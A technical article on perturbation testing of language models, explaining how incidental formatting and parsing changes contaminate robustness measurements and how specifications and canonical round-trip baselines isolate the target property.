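# Keeping Incidental Changes Out of Perturbation Tests of Language Models

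## What a perturbation test measures and how incidental changes enter it

A perturbation test measures whether a language model's answer depends on one chosen property of a question, called the target property. This may be the question's wording, the numbers in it, the order of its answer options or, in program code, the names of the variables. The tester takes an item from an existing test, deliberately changes the target property (the perturbation), gives the model both versions and compares the answers. Benchmark scores usually come from a single phrasing and layout of each question, so a high score does not show how well the model would do with a different phrasing or layout.

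A short example, with a question any current model can answer:

| Version | Text | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mia buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each. How much does she pay? | 12 dollars |
| New wording | Mia purchases 4 pens at 3 dollars each. How much does she pay? | 12 dollars |
| New quantity | Mia buys 5 pens at 3 dollars each. How much does she pay? | 15 dollars |
| New wording, as a careless script might produce it | Mia purchases 4 pens at three dollars each. (line break) How much does she pay? | 12 dollars |

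The new wording should not change the answer but the new quantity should, so a model fails if it moves away from 12 in the first case or stays at 12 in the second. Some tests deliberately pair the two kinds of change. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), a benchmark on judging whether two programs do the same thing, starts from an if-else statement and negates its condition. One version also swaps the two branches, which restores the original behaviour, while the other leaves them in place, so the behaviour is reversed. Both versions contain the same negation, so the negation alone cannot explain a difference in how a model treats them.

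The last row of the table has a different problem. The tester wanted a synonym, but the method also spelled out a number and added a line break. The spelled-out number and the line break are incidental changes, which are differences between the original and perturbed items that the method introduces along with the intended one. If a model gets the first row right and the last row wrong, we can't tell from those two answers which of the three differences caused the error.

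Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, use the term superficial "contaminations" for incidental changes, especially to formatting, that the pipeline introduces into a perturbed test set. In this field, "contamination" more often means data contamination, in which test items have leaked into a model's training data, so the model may have memorised the answers. Writing fresh questions fixes data contamination but does not remove a line break that a script adds to every perturbed item. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, makes the same distinction, noting that scores on a benchmark free of leaked items can still vary a great deal with how testers administer it. Both problems can affect the same item. If a model has memorised the original text, any alteration may disturb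 its recall, whether it is an intended synonym or an incidental line break.

### Splitting the observed change

For a whole test set the tester usually reports a difference between two accuracies, and that difference has three parts:

observed change = effect of the target property + effect of incidental changes + noise

Noise here is the variation that would occur even if the items did not change, since many models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

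Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 original items right and 730 of the reworded ones, a drop of 7 points. The tester then makes a control version that goes through every step of the pipeline except the synonym substitution. The number is still written out in words and the line break is still added, but Mia still "buys" her pens. The model gets 760 of these right, so the pipeline's incidental changes account for four of the seven points and the synonym accounts for the other three. Without the control, a report could have attributed the whole drop to the synonym.

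To estimate the noise, the tester sends the original prompts twice and finds that 50 of the 1,000 items change between right and wrong, about equally in each direction. If those changes are independent, the net gap between two identical runs has a standard deviation of about √50, or seven items, which is 0.7 percentage points. Noise of that size could explain a remainder of one point but is unlikely to produce a remainder of three.

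The sum is exact only if wording matters equally in both layouts, and it may not. Let the tester make one more version by hand, with the synonym in the original layout, and let the model get 790 of those right:

| | Original layout | Layout after the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% | 76% |
| New wording | 79% | 73% |

The synonym lowers the score by one point in the first layout and by three in the second. Changing only the layout lowers it by four, so the two changes together would lower it by five if their effects simply added. They lower it by seven, and the extra two points are an interaction. Each figure for wording is correct for its own layout. A tester whose tools can only produce the second layout, shown in the right-hand column, should report the three points as the effect of wording in that layout.

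The combined effect of two changes can also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If each change alone lowers the score by ten points and both make the model fail the same items, together they lower it by ten points, not twenty. An incidental change that makes items easier can also hide a real loss, so an observed change of zero does not prove that the model is robust. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026), a test of tools that revise Java code in response to reviewers' comments, applies its perturbations one at a time to avoid interactions. This keeps the deliberate perturbations from interacting with each other, but each one is still accompanied by any incidental changes the pipeline makes.

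### Where incidental changes come from

Parsing is the most mechanical source of incidental changes. To alter code reliably, a program parses the text into a syntax tree, changes the tree and writes it out again as text. *Consistent or Sensitive?* does this with a strict Java parser, which guarantees that the result is valid Java. But unless a tool takes special care to preserve the original line breaks and spacing, it replaces them with its own. The COBOL pipeline of Ackerman and colleagues changes the layout even when the perturbation only puts names into capitals. Some long lines break in new places, and a space appears after commas at line ends.

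Templates and model rewriting can introduce subtler incidental changes because they can alter how hard an item is. A template that swaps the numbers in a school mathematics problem may make the arithmetic harder, a complaint critics made about the 2024 benchmark GSM-Symbolic. A language model asked to paraphrase may also tidy the text. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is a large study of how meaning-preserving perturbations change benchmark scores. When GPT-4o paraphrased the test questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 43.5% on the originals to between 45.3% and 46.7% on three kinds of paraphrase. The researchers suggest that models may be robust to free rewording, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. The accuracies alone are not enough to decide between these explanations.

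A perturbation can also remove information unintentionally. For example, replacing the variable name `total_price` with gibberish deletes a clue to what the program does. *Exploring and Lifting the Robustness of LLM-powered Automated Program Repair* (2024) therefore keeps the old name and appends a fixed marker and a counter, so that any loss of performance comes from the perturbation and not from lost information.

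Further changes enter after the item is finished. The code that assembles the prompt may relabel the options from A, B, C to I, II, III without updating an instruction to answer with a letter. The tokeniser, which cuts text into the short pieces the model processes, may cut a word differently when a capital or an extra space is added. Romanou and colleagues point out that versions a person would call equivalent can reach the model as quite different sequences.

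Finally, a format change can affect scoring by altering whether a program recognises a correct answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five prompt wrappers on four models and seven tasks, and found that much of the difference in accuracy was associated with whether the answers could be parsed. In *Brittlebench*, word-level perturbations lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems scored by running the model's code. The models had copied the broken words of the prompt into their programs, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`. The intended logic was still there, but the code would not run, so the fall in score did not reflect a loss of programming ability.

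### FormatSpread and the size of formatting effects

Incidental changes matter because models are sensitive to small differences in format. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) made this problem widely known. Its method, FormatSpread, defines which formats count as equivalent and finds the best and worst of them with little computation.

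A small grammar defines which prompt formats are equivalent. A format consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Another string, such as a newline or a pair of vertical bars, joins one field to the next. Lists of options also have a numbering style (letters, Roman numerals) and a wrapper (round or square brackets). Two formats are equivalent if the same rules build them from the same descriptors and they differ only in separators, joining strings, capitals and numbering. For example, `Passage: {} || Answer: {}` and `PASSAGE {} \n ANSWER {}` are equivalent, where the braces stand for text and `\n` for a newline. The grammar excludes synonyms for the descriptors, since replacing "Passage" with "Text" might shift the meaning. It also excludes unnatural mixtures, such as a newline inside a field when the fields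 share one line. If the options change from letters to numerals, the instruction changes to match.

The spread is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. Trying 320 formats on 1,000 items would take 320,000 evaluations per task, so FormatSpread treats the choice of format as a bandit problem, using earlier results to choose which format to test next. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far. It draws a random value from each distribution, evaluates the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, updates that format's distribution and repeats. It uses half its evaluations to find the best format this way and the other half to find the worst, by choosing the lowest draw instead and keeping all the earlier results. With 51,200 evaluations, its estimate was within one point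 of the true spread, compared with four points when the evaluations were divided equally among the formats.

The tests covered LLaMA-2 in three sizes, Falcon-7B in two versions and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or more solved examples in the prompt. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The most quoted figure, 76 points, is for LLaMA-2-13B. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56. These results are now dated, since they describe models from 2022 and 2023.

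The spread also overstates the effect of a typical accidental change, because it compares two extremes and grows as one tries more formats. The same work also measured the effect of a single change to a single element, which is more useful to someone building perturbation tests. When Sclar and colleagues scored by ranking the probabilities of the permitted answers, 11% of such changes moved accuracy by five points or more, compared with 24% when they matched the beginning of the generated text. Their most striking examples, which they picked for their size, are the kind of edits a script makes without anyone noticing. Dropping the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on one task from 4.3% to 82.6%, and dropping the space after a double colon raised it on another from 41.8% to 61.6%.

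They also could not predict whether a format change would raise or lower accuracy. When they made two single changes in a row, accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about a third of cases, which is what chance would give (though with 250 items per format, sampling error must account for some of the unpredictability). Formats that suited one model did not reliably suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, the trailing model led by at least two points under a second format 14% of the time. A tester therefore cannot look up the usual effect of a line break and subtract it, but has to measure the incidental effect on the model and task being tested.

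### Newer models

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, used the same grammar of formats to compare five methods of reducing the sensitivity (four in the later published abstract). They tested eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 52 tasks, with ten formats per task. Batch Calibration, which did best, averages the model's preference for each answer option over a batch of items and subtracts that average. This removes a general lean towards, say, option A. It raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six. However, it assumes that the correct answers are fairly evenly distributed, and its performance fell more than any other method's when one answer was correct for 90% of the items. Fine-tuning the models on many formats raised accuracy considerably but reduced the spread on only one of the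 eight.

These methods change the model or the way it answers, and they leave any incidental changes in the test set. A tester usually wants to know about the model as it is. Still, the disappointing result for fine-tuning suggests that exposure to varied formats is not enough by itself to make a model insensitive to them.

The scoring rule mattered as much as any remedy. When Gemma 2 9B generated its answers, its accuracy across formats averaged 55%, plus or minus 32 points (two standard deviations). Ranking the answer options by probability gave 66%, plus or minus three points. Only the way of obtaining the answer differed, so much of the apparent format sensitivity may arise in that last step. However, ranking needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

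The study also ran two of the stronger models of the time on ten of the tasks. GPT-4.1 had an average spread of 3.2 points and DeepSeek V3 had 4.5, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some tasks the two larger models still reached eight to ten points. This is a large improvement on 2023, but the formatting effects are still as large as many of the effects that perturbation tests look for. All of these tasks have a correct answer. *EvalSafetyGap* treats format sensitivity as a concern that still has to be checked in tests of safety behaviour, because the evidence so far comes from tests of capability.

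*Brittlebench* is the broadest of the recent measurements. Romanou and colleagues applied 15 perturbations to six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Some perturbations introduce typos, split words or drop function words. Others pad the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or newlines, add a persona or an emotional appeal, or paraphrase. The main models were six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, plus Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The researchers scored the open models by the probabilities of the answer options and the commercial models by the letter they produced, so a comparison between the two groups reflects both robustness and scoring method.

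The March 2026 version reports drops of up to 12%. That figure comes from adding newline padding to prompts with solved examples, which lowered Qwen3 4B's score from 56.0% to 43.1%. In the October 2026 revision, the same combination gains 0.4 points from a baseline of 75.0%. Whatever changed in the set-up between the two sets of runs moved this model's baseline by 19 points, more than the padding did in either version, so figures from the two versions should not be mixed. The revision also reports larger drops for other combinations, such as Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks are put around prompts without solved examples. Padding barely changes the commercial models' scores, but typos lower Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points and GPT-5's by 9.3.

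A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This count includes swaps between models that were nearly level, so it overstates how often a clear winner loses its place. The rank correlation with the original order was between 0.63 and 0.74 after padding with quotation marks or newlines, but above 0.9 after adding spaces around punctuation. The effects of paired perturbations were not additive. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's score by up to about 45%, far more than either perturbation alone, and reversing the order of a pair could change the result.

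*Brittlebench* also divides the variance in scores between item difficulty and perturbation. It scores each answer 1 or 0, then computes each item's mean and variance over all conditions, including the original. The variance of the item means is the part due to difficulty, and the mean of the item variances is the part due to perturbation. The two parts sum to the total variance.

For example, a model might answer four items, each under four conditions. It gets the first right every time, the second never, the third twice and the fourth three times. The item means are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75, with a variance of 0.137. The variances within items are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.1875, with a mean of 0.109. Perturbation accounts for 0.109 of the total variance of 0.246, or 44%.

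On the real data, the perturbation share was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The share can be this large even when accuracy drops only slightly, because an item that goes from wrong to right adds as much variance as one that goes from right to wrong. It also depends on which perturbations are chosen, and a harsher set would raise it. Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so when a model's output is partly random, as it can be through a commercial interface, the perturbation share includes the noise term.

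This share also includes the incidental changes. That is defensible in a study of how models handle messy input, because the study is meant to measure all of the messiness. But a tester who wants to know about wording alone cannot get the answer from this share, because the decomposition has no control version.

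## Specifying what may change and what must stay fixed

A tester who wants to measure the effect of wording alone has to decide what counts as wording before writing any code. Contractions might count, or a change from active to passive voice, or neither. If the tester doesn't decide in advance, whatever the script does becomes the definition. A written specification states the target property, the parts of the prompt that must stay byte-identical, the other properties that may change and by how much, and the expected effect on the correct answer.

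Software testers have a notation for the target property and the expected effect. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a perturbation test as a metamorphic relation, a rule that links two inputs to their outputs:

R_input(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_output(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the model. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₂) should equal f(x₁). The rule compares the model's two outputs, so it doesn't require an answer key, but a model that is wrong in the same way both times will pass. Cho and colleagues also divide each input into a text and the instruction for handling it, and perturb only the text.

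The notation has no way to restrict changes to the rest of the text, so it allows incidental ones. A paraphrase with an added line break is still a paraphrase, so it satisfies the input relation. Even a reasonable relation can fail on particular texts. Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. They attribute most of the false alarms to the method's limitations with natural language.

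### A worked specification for synonyms

Take a multiple-choice question about warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The correct answer is the INR, a measure of clotting time.

> A patient who takes 5 mg of warfarin daily begins a course of antibiotics. Which blood test should the doctor order first?
>
> A. Serum sodium  B. INR  C. Fasting glucose  D. Serum amylase

| Part of the specification | Content |
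|---|---|
| Target property | The choice of two content words in the question. A synonym replaces each, with the same part of speech and the sense the word has in this sentence. |
| Byte-identical | The system prompt, the instruction and any solved examples; the four options, their letters and their order; "5 mg", "warfarin" and "first"; all punctuation, spacing and line breaks; every word not replaced. |
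| May drift | Characters in the question: up to 10% per item. Tokens: up to three more or fewer, counted with each tested model's own tokeniser. Reading level: up to 0.3 school grades, averaged over the whole set. |
| Expected effect | The correct answer remains B. |
| Ineligible words | Technical terms, names, parts of fixed phrases, and any word that also appears in an option. |
| Items without two eligible words | Drop from both the original and the perturbed set. |

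Under these rules, "begins" becomes "starts" and "doctor" becomes "physician". The question still has 22 words but grows from 122 to 125 characters. The word-sense requirement rules out substitutions such as "arrange" for "order", which a synonym dictionary might offer.

A published example shows why the options belong on the byte-identical list. For *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model replace words with synonyms in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. In an item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the model also rewrote the options, changing the correct one from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", even though the prompt had asked it to preserve specialist terms. "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, so the new version is harder because it tests whether a model can recognise the theory without its name.

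Locking the options creates a smaller problem. If the question and the correct option share a word, a model may use the match as a clue, and replacing that word in the question with a synonym removes the clue. The specification therefore rules out replacing question words that also appear in an option.

The drift limits are matters of judgement, and some measures work poorly on single items. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, a common readability formula, combines words per sentence with syllables per word. In a 22-word question, one extra syllable raises the grade by 11.8/22, or about half a school grade. "Physician" adds a syllable and "starts" removes one, so the grade stays the same here, but either swap alone would change it by more than most testers would accept. For such measures, a limit on the average over the set is more sensible.

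A small drift also doesn't guarantee that an edit is harmless. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes a library of perturbations from IBM Research, includes an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Replacing "of" with "off" in one question left the token count at 20, but a model's correct answer became wrong. The limits exclude large differences, and the logged values let the tester check later whether the changed answers cluster in the items that drifted most.

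The expected effect concerns each item's correct answer, not the average score. In Tran's data, swapping easily confused words such as "of" and "off" lowered mean accuracy over 1,172 items by only 0.85 points, although about fifty answers changed on each model.

Kostić and colleagues also required their rewriting model to list every replacement it made. A tester can use such a list to check the parts that must stay byte-identical, by running a program that undoes the replacements and compares the result with the original. Any remaining difference is an incidental change.

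### The same meaning with a different answer

It is tempting to write "preserves meaning" in the specification and take the unchanged answer for granted. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey, keep the two ideas apart. Whether a perturbation preserves meaning is a fact about the two texts, while whether it preserves the label is a fact about their correct answers under a particular task. All four combinations occur:

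| | Correct answer stays | Correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning stays** | Mia "buys" pens → Mia "purchases" pens | "I should be grateful for a reply" → "Drop me a line", where the task is to label the message formal or casual |
| **Meaning changes** | Mia buys 4 pens → Mia buys 4 pencils | Mia buys 4 pens → Mia buys 5 pens |

In the formality task, both messages ask for a reply, and a check for preserved meaning would rightly pass the pair. But the label depends on style, so the correct answer changes from formal to casual. A tester who expects no change would count a model's correct response as a failure.

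Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, and the expected result of similar edits varies with the task. Changing the capitals in a question should not change the answer. In sentiment analysis, putting nouns and adjectives in capitals should strengthen the sentiment, as should replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark. But reversing the case of every character should not change the sentiment, presumably because nobody reads that as emphasis.

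In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues define preserved meaning through the task. A perturbation qualifies if it doesn't change the expected answer or remove information needed to reach it. This is the right criterion for a specification, but it means that an edit approved for one benchmark must be approved again for the next.

### Isolating one property

Keeping each edit small is one way to isolate a property. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) defines 17 kinds of modification, most of them organised by level of language, from spelling through word formation and syntax to dialect. GPT-4o made the edits, and the researchers discarded versions whose Levenshtein distance from the original was too large. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. For the classification tasks, annotators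 then checked whether each remaining version contained the intended modification and read fluently. Depending on the kind of modification, they kept between 50% (adding or removing prefixes and suffixes) and 93% (casual style).

Other annotators assigned new labels without seeing the old ones. This was necessary because even a drastic edit doesn't always change the correct answer. Negation, for example, changed the correct label in 53% of the sentiment items. For the generation tasks, the researchers checked the items themselves and also looked for changes in difficulty. They rejected one edit that extended a ban on capital letters to punctuation. The edit was fluent and correctly made, but it made the instruction much harder to follow.

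A short edit can change several properties at once or nearly reverse a sentence's meaning, and edit distance can't detect either problem. One of FLUKE's prompts illustrates compound words by changing "easy" to "a no-brainer", which also makes the sentence casual and adds an article. FLUKE also gives "suspect" and "doubt" as an example of synonyms, though "I suspect he left" and "I doubt he left" are close to opposites.

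The specification has to name the task because the same change can affect one task much more than another. Otmakhova and colleagues measured the share of items that flip in either direction. Averaged over the models tested, switching between active and passive voice flipped 26.2% of items that ask which person a pronoun refers to, but only 2.6% of school mathematics problems. With about 100 items per modification, each item counts for about one percentage point. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also ran with random sampling, so some of their flips would have occurred on unchanged text.

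#### Separate pipelines for words and syntax

Kostić and colleagues gave each property its own pipeline. The lexical pipeline is the synonym rewriter described above. The syntactic one parses each sentence, identifies its subject, object and other main parts, and allows a transformation only if the sentence meets set conditions. A sentence can be made passive, for example, only if it has a subject and a direct object, its subject isn't "it" and its main verb isn't "have". A language model instructed to keep the content then carries out the chosen transformation.

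The researchers ran 23 models on three benchmarks: MMLU, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) and AMEGA (open-ended clinical questions).

| Average drop | Lexical | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD, word overlap with the reference answer (F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA, score out of 50 | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on grammar. But their two pipelines also differ in how much they change, so the results may partly reflect that difference. The lexical pipeline rewrites whole items. The syntactic one rearranges main clauses where a rule allows it, and in the Maslow example it left the options unchanged.

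Damaged answer options could explain part of the large drop on MMLU. On SQuAD, where the researchers told the model not to change the answer in the passage, the two kinds of perturbation had nearly equal effects, though SQuAD is also a different kind of task. The ranking of models on MMLU hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between the original and lexical versions, as one would expect if some items had become harder for every model. Rerunning the lexical pipeline with the answer options locked would show whether damaged options contributed to the drop.

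#### Measured severity and admission gates

The specification should also state how strong each perturbation is. A generator asked for a "mild" paraphrase may not produce one, so Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, labels each item by its actual severity. The study applies seven families of perturbation, each at five levels, to 100 school mathematics problems. Six should preserve the answer: paraphrase, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant context, extra length and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response changes from a number to a refusal.

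Each candidate must pass admission gates before it enters the test set. A structural gate checks that the quantities needed for the answer are still present. Depending on the family, a language model also checks that the new text entails the original, or that an inserted sentence is irrelevant. For the seventh family, the gate confirms that the question is unanswerable. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed.

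For most families, severity is the share of the character sequence that changed, 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T the combined length of the two texts. Applied to the problem about Mia's pens from the previous section, it gives these values:

| Edit | Severity | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "4 pens" becomes "5 pens" | 0.02 | Changes |
| "buys" becomes "purchases" | 0.08 | Stays |
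| The two sentences swap places | 0.40 | Stays |

The measure is easy to reproduce, but it describes the surface, not the meaning or difficulty. Golsefid sets separate bands for each family, so levels within a family are reasonably comparable, but level 3 of one family is not equivalent to level 3 of another.

This matters when reading the headline curve, which pools all the families. For o4-mini, the strongest of the four models tested, accuracy falls from 98% on the original problems to 65% at level 5. Most of that drop reflects a change in the type of question rather than stronger perturbation. Level 5 includes questions with an impossible premise, and o4-mini and two other models handled only 7 to 8% of those correctly. Within the five families that alter surface form or surrounding context, o4-mini kept at least 80% of its original accuracy at every level.

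### The perturber library

Two studies that both report "typos" may have made quite different edits. IBM's perturber, an open-source library, gives each perturbation a fixed name and definition so that different studies can apply the same one. Its catalogue has 68 entries in 11 families, including words, characters, layout, padding and paraphrase. Every request takes the form `perturb(text, name, params, seed)` and applies exactly one entry.

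The seed fixes the random choices, such as which word receives a typo, and defaults to zero. The rule-based perturbations always return the same output for the same text, settings and seed. Sixteen others call a language model, and their output may vary even when all three are the same. A single seed tests only one random draw, so a serious test should repeat the run with several seeds and record them.

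A call that applies only one edit can still change several properties. The entry `punctuation_drop` removes final punctuation and also lowercases the first letter of each sentence, while `realistic_typos` mixes misspellings with merged words and capitalization errors. Both imitate real users well, but a specification that names either one as its target property has to allow all the changes that entry makes.

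An entry called `baseline` returns the text unchanged, so running it through the rest of the test harness reveals changes that the harness makes. This run can't reveal changes made inside another perturbation, such as the new spacing that parsing can leave in structured data. The tester still needs a control version that passes through the same code as that perturbation to detect those changes.

The catalogue also flags each entry as in or out of scope. In-scope entries are natural changes that preserve meaning and that a real user could produce. Eight entries are out of scope, including edits that hide instructions in invisible characters, and a robustness test can filter them out. The flag describes the edit in general, not its effect on a particular task. For instance, putting a whole text into capitals is in scope, but it may well change the right answer in a test of sentiment strength.

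To combine edits, the user passes the output of one call to the next, and the order then matters. Tran's example starts from "hello world":

| Order | After the first edit | After the second edit |
|---|---|---|
| Title case, then merge the words | Hello World | HelloWorld |
| Merge the words, then title case | helloworld | Helloworld |

A specification for combined edits must state their order. Capitalizing each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", where the second capital still marks the word boundary. Removing the space first gives "Helloworld", which doesn't mark the boundary.

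### What single edits miss

Testing one edit at a time makes it possible to attribute an effect, but real messages often contain several irregularities at once. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, tested whether results for single edits predict the result for both. They prepared four versions of each item: the original, one with grammar and word choice modelled on learners of English, one with typos, and one with both. On the multiple-choice benchmarks the answer options stayed fixed throughout. Their interaction score is

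δ = (drop from grammar + drop from typos) − drop from both

A negative score means that the combination does more damage than the sum.

GPT-5.2 scored 96.8% on the original problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its score fell to 71.7% with grammar modelled on Arabic speakers, 91.0% with the heaviest typos, and 64.6% with both. The separate drops of 25.1 and 5.8 points add up to 30.9, close to the combined drop of 32.2 (δ = −1.3 points), so the single edits predict the combination well here.

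The losses from separate changes don't always add up to the loss from combining them. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B lost on average about 11 points less under the combination than the sum of its separate losses, perhaps in part because accuracy on four-option questions has a floor near 25%. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 0 to 5, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.15 points more than the sum. None of these figures isolates sensitivity to form, because human raters found the content intact in only 60 to 73% of the prompts with altered grammar.

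Testing a single edit per prompt, such as one typo, also reveals little about how the effect changes with more edits. When Romanou and colleagues increased the number of typos per prompt, accuracy fell fairly steadily in the two large open models they examined. Extra spaces and newlines made little difference even when there were many, while adding more quotation marks lowered accuracy further.

Testing every combination is impractical, since perturber's catalogue allows 4,422 ordered pairs, even without the unchanged control and before any settings are chosen. It is more practical to specify and test the single edits first, then add the few combinations that will occur in use. The edits can be applied in the order they would arise in real text. A writer chooses words before mistyping them, and Liu and colleagues also applied the typos last. Each combination needs its own line in the specification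 and all four versions of every item, because computing the interaction requires the two single-edit versions.

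## Converting items to a canonical form before perturbing them

Tools that parse an item and write it out again often cannot avoid changing characters outside the target property, even if the specification forbids such changes. One solution is for the tester to put the original item through the same process, converting it to a canonical form, a single standard way of writing it. The tester then compares the perturbed version with this converted original instead of the benchmark text.

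The procedure has five steps:

1. Parse the item into a structure, such as a syntax tree for code or a list of fields for a multiple-choice question.
2. Write the structure out with a serialiser, a program that turns it back into text. The result is the canonical original.
3. Apply the perturbation to a copy of the structure.
4. Write the changed structure out with the same serialiser and the same settings.
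5. Compare the two texts, and reject the item if they differ anywhere the specification does not allow.

If x is the raw item, P the parser, S the serialiser and T the perturbation, the model receives S(P(x)) as the unperturbed version and S(T(P(x))) as the perturbed one. Converting x to S(P(x)) is called a round trip, since the item is parsed and then serialised without being perturbed. Both versions go through P and S, so T is the only step they do not share.

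### Renaming a variable in Python

Python's standard library includes a module, `ast`, that parses a program into an abstract syntax tree and writes the tree out as code. The tree holds the program's operations, names and values, but no layout and no comments. Suppose a test item asks what this function returns for 4 pens at 3 dollars each:

```python
def bill(count, price):
  # price is for one pen
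  unit = "dollars"
  total = count*price
  return str(total) + " " + unit
```

The tester wants to know whether the answer, "12 dollars", depends on the name `total`, and renames it to `amount` in the tree. Written out again, the program looks like this:

```python
def bill(count, price):
    unit = 'dollars'
    amount = count * price
    return str(amount) + ' ' + unit
```

Besides the name change, the comment is gone, the indentation has grown from two spaces to four, the double quotes have become single quotes, and there are now spaces around the multiplication sign. Only the first of the five raw lines is unchanged.

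The canonical original comes from the same parser and serialiser, with no renaming in between:

```python
def bill(count, price):
    unit = 'dollars'
    total = count * price
    return str(total) + ' ' + unit
```

The canonical version differs from the perturbed version only in the variable's name, which changes on two lines. This is the right comparison because neither version has the comment and both have the same layout.

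### What a wrong baseline does to a result

Results in *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) show how much the choice of baseline can matter. ReCode is a benchmark of more than 30 perturbations for models that write Python functions. For perturbations that change the task description or the function's name, the baseline is the ordinary prompt, which contains the function's first line and its description. Other perturbations change the syntax or format of code, so they need code to work on. For these, the researchers added the first half of a correct solution to the prompt.

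Half a solution makes the task easier. The counts below are for CodeGen-2B-mono, a small code model of the time, on the 164 problems of HumanEval:

| Prompt | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 38 | 0.232 |
| Prompt with half a solution | 66 | 0.402 |
| Prompt with half a solution, worst case under format changes | 44 | 0.268 |

In the last row, the model solves 22 fewer problems after format changes than it did with the matching prompt, a drop of a third. ReCode uses the matching prompt as its baseline and reports this drop. A tester who used the ordinary prompt as the baseline would wrongly conclude that format changes help the model solve six more problems.

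The loss of 22 problems overstates the effect of a typical format change, however, because the worst-case score counts a problem as solved only if the model succeeds under every format perturbation, including five random versions of any perturbation that involves chance. The results for variable names are easier to interpret because the researchers list them separately. The model solved 68 problems when another model, CodeBERT, chose the new name, 65 when the name was `VAR_0`, and 60 when it was a random string of letters and digits. Compared with 66, these results range from a gain of two to a loss of six, although all three look like large gains over 38. Even the loss of six may partly reflect the scoring, since the model had to succeed on all five versions of the random names but on only one version of `VAR_0`.

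Even when prompts are of the same kind, the tools can introduce differences between them. ReCode's printed example of adding an empty line after the code also changes the condition `if s[i] == ch:` to `if (s[i] == ch):` and removes a space before a colon. These may be slips in preparing the examples. If the test data contain them too, the measured effect of an empty line includes the effect of the extra brackets, and only a baseline processed by the same code would remove that added effect.

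The baseline also needs as many attempts as the perturbed prompts. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, extended ReCode to Java, C++ and JavaScript and kept its matching prompts. They made five versions with every perturbation, even where some of the five were identical. They give a sampling temperature of 0.2, which leaves some randomness in the output, though they also describe their scoring as greedy, meaning without randomness. If all five versions must succeed, a model that solves an unchanged prompt 90% of the time solves five identical copies only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. A perturbation that did nothing would then seem to lower the score by 31 points. To avoid this, the tester can also run the unperturbed prompt five times and require all five to succeed.

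### A code-revision study without a round-trip baseline

*Consistent or Sensitive?*, which tests code-revision tools, lacks a baseline of this kind. The researchers applied nine kinds of perturbation to 2,032 Java methods, including renaming variables and wrapping a method's body in a try-catch block, which handles errors. Their framework uses the JavaParser library to write out each perturbed version from a syntax tree. But the tools receive the original methods only as they appear in the dataset, never parsed and written out again without a perturbation.

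A fine-tuned LLaMA model had the largest reported loss, 45.3% of its exact matches. This figure combines the effect of the perturbation with the effect of any layout change the framework made. JavaParser has both a standard printer and one that preserves the original layout, so the size of the layout effect depends on which printer the researchers used.

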